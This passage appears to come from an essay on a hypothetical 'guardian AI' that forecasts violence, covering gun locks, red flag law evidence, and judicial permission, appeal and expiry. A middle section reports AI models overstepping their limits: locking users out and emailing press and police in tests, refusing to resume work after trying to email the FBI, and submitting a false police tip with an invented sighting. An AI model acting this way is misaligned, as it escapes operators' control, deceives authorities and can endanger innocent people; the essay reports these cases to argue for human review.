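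Bringsjord and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that criminals could buy guns without locks. The reply is that AI outside the weapon could watch for armed men travelling through a city full of sensors, but this brings back the surveillance that the lock seemed to avoid. The second is that hackers could remove the software. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that engineers could build it into the hardware, though they admit that this needs more discussion. Americans also own hundreds of millions of guns without such a lock.

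Even so, the gun lock is a good model for early protection. The man keeps his liberty all week and loses the use of the gun only when he aims it at someone. Bringsjord and colleagues likewise suggest cars that would shut down if the driver was drunk. Such a car responds to the driver's current condition, so nobody has to forecast a crash.

### What gun-removal orders have achieved

Under a "red flag" law, the police can ask a judge for an order to take someone's guns, and in many states the person's relatives can too. The judge can usually issue a first order without hearing from the owner, but it lasts a few weeks at most. The court can extend it, typically for up to a year, only after a hearing at which the owner can reply.

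The best evidence on these orders concerns suicide. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut between 1999 and 2013 and estimated that they prevented about one suicide for every ten to twenty people who lost their guns. The estimate depends on how many of them later killed themselves by other means, and on how much deadlier their attempts would probably have been with a gun. If it is roughly right, the orders are worthwhile as long as saving one life matters more than letting twenty people keep their guns during that time.

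A guardian AI could not count that benefit, because it does not coerce people for their own good. It would have to justify each order by the danger to others, and there is less evidence that the orders reduce that danger. Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 cases in California in which officials used an order after someone threatened a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had happened by the time of the 2019 study, but it had no comparison group, and most people who make such threats never carry them out. Veronica Pear and colleagues compared San Diego County with similar places and detected no fall in gun violence after officials there began using the orders. However, a few hundred orders in a county of over three million people might save several lives without measurably changing the total amount of gun violence.

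The evidence closest to the angry man's case comes from a different kind of law, which disarms people under domestic violence restraining orders. April Zeoli and colleagues compared American states and found about 10 per cent fewer killings of partners where such laws were in force. Those states may differ from the others in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole difference. Judges also usually issue these orders because of something the person has already done, such as a beating or a threat, rather than because of a forecast.

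### When an AI contacts the police by itself

Every response above that involves the police begins with a report. At OpenAI, staff decide whether to make one. A guardian AI might make a report without asking anybody. AI systems have already tried to do this, though none of the known cases involved a predicted attack.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes took drastic action in tests. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the company's account. The model might lock users out of their systems or email the press and the police if testers gave it command-line access, told it to take initiative and showed it serious wrongdoing by those users. An Anthropic researcher said that this did not happen in normal use. The company warned that the model could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

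Another test shows that an AI can treat even a $2 fee as a crime. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* recounts how Anthropic and a safety company called Andon Labs had Claude run an office vending machine business. According to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*, Claude shut the business down after ten days without a sale, then noticed that someone was still charging it the fee. It wrote an email to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The team was monitoring its outgoing messages and blocked the email. When they told Claude to carry on, it refused and insisted that the matter now belonged to the police.

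On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website where the public can send information about killings in Philadelphia. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" at the time, though it had seen nobody. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls this the first known case of its kind and says the model left the name and contact fields blank.

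The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic conceded the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". So the tip is probably weak evidence of how eager AI systems are to catch criminals. The model was doing an exercise and apparently treated a police form like any other.

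The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover what had happened and another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company stopped the testing process and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. It described the effects as minimal, and in this case they were, but a more detailed tip with a working telephone number might have led officers to question an innocent man.

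In two of these cases, something outside the model stopped the message. The designers of a guardian AI should not rely on the AI to judge its own reports. They can route every message to the police through a person who can see the evidence, and the police can require these messages to be labelled as coming from an AI. If there is no time for a person to review a message, the AI could call the emergency number as any neighbour would, and keep a full record for someone to examine the same day.

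A commentary from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, predicts that lawmakers will insist that AIs report crimes once they know AIs can. The author thinks the victims would mostly be curious people, such as someone who asks how a nuclear bomb works, and researchers testing the system. A malicious user who learned what a guardian AI reports could also plant false evidence to send armed officers to an enemy's house. These are good reasons to keep reporting optional for the AI and to make a human responsible for each report.

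### Permission, appeal and expiry

A guardian AI that made a forecast, judged it and acted on it would have nobody to correct its mistakes. When there are hours or days to spare, a judge should decide whether to use force, as under red flag laws. The AI can apply for an order on Thursday, show the judge the man's message and the gun purchase, and explain why warning the woman would not be enough. In 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that disarms people under domestic violence restraining orders, stressing that a court had first found that the man in the case posed a credible threat to someone's safety.

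If anyone uses the minimiser's formula, legislators should set its numbers. The choice between 100 and 250 decided whether 10,089 people kept their liberty. Neither engineers working in private nor a company that fears lawsuits over missed attacks should make that choice.

A guardian AI that acts within a second cannot ask a judge first. The law can instead approve a narrow response in advance, as it does for a bank vault that locks itself during a robbery. It might allow the AI to jam a gun that someone is pointing at a person, but not to shoot the gunman. A mistake does little harm if the approved response is mild and reversible, but the case for letting a machine choose a response alone weakens as the response becomes more violent. Even when the response is approved, an investigator should promptly examine each use, and the owner should pay anyone whom the machine wrongly stopped.

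Appeals are difficult because nobody can prove what he was not going to do. But the angry man can dispute facts. He can show that a friend sent the message from his phone as a joke, or that he bought the gun for a shooting club he has belonged to for years. He can also argue that something milder would keep her safe, such as giving the gun to his brother. To do this, he needs a lawyer and access to the evidence. If the AI cannot give reasons that a judge can check, the judge should refuse the order, however accurate the AI has been.

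Each order should also expire automatically. The AI forecast an attack on Saturday, so a short detention should lapse on Sunday unless someone produces new evidence. Officials should not treat a quiet weekend as proof that the detention worked. An order to keep the gun from him could reasonably last longer, because he loses less by it and might plan another attack. Renewals should also be limited, because an AI that finds a new 2 per cent risk every month could keep a man under restraint for years without having to show that he had done anything.
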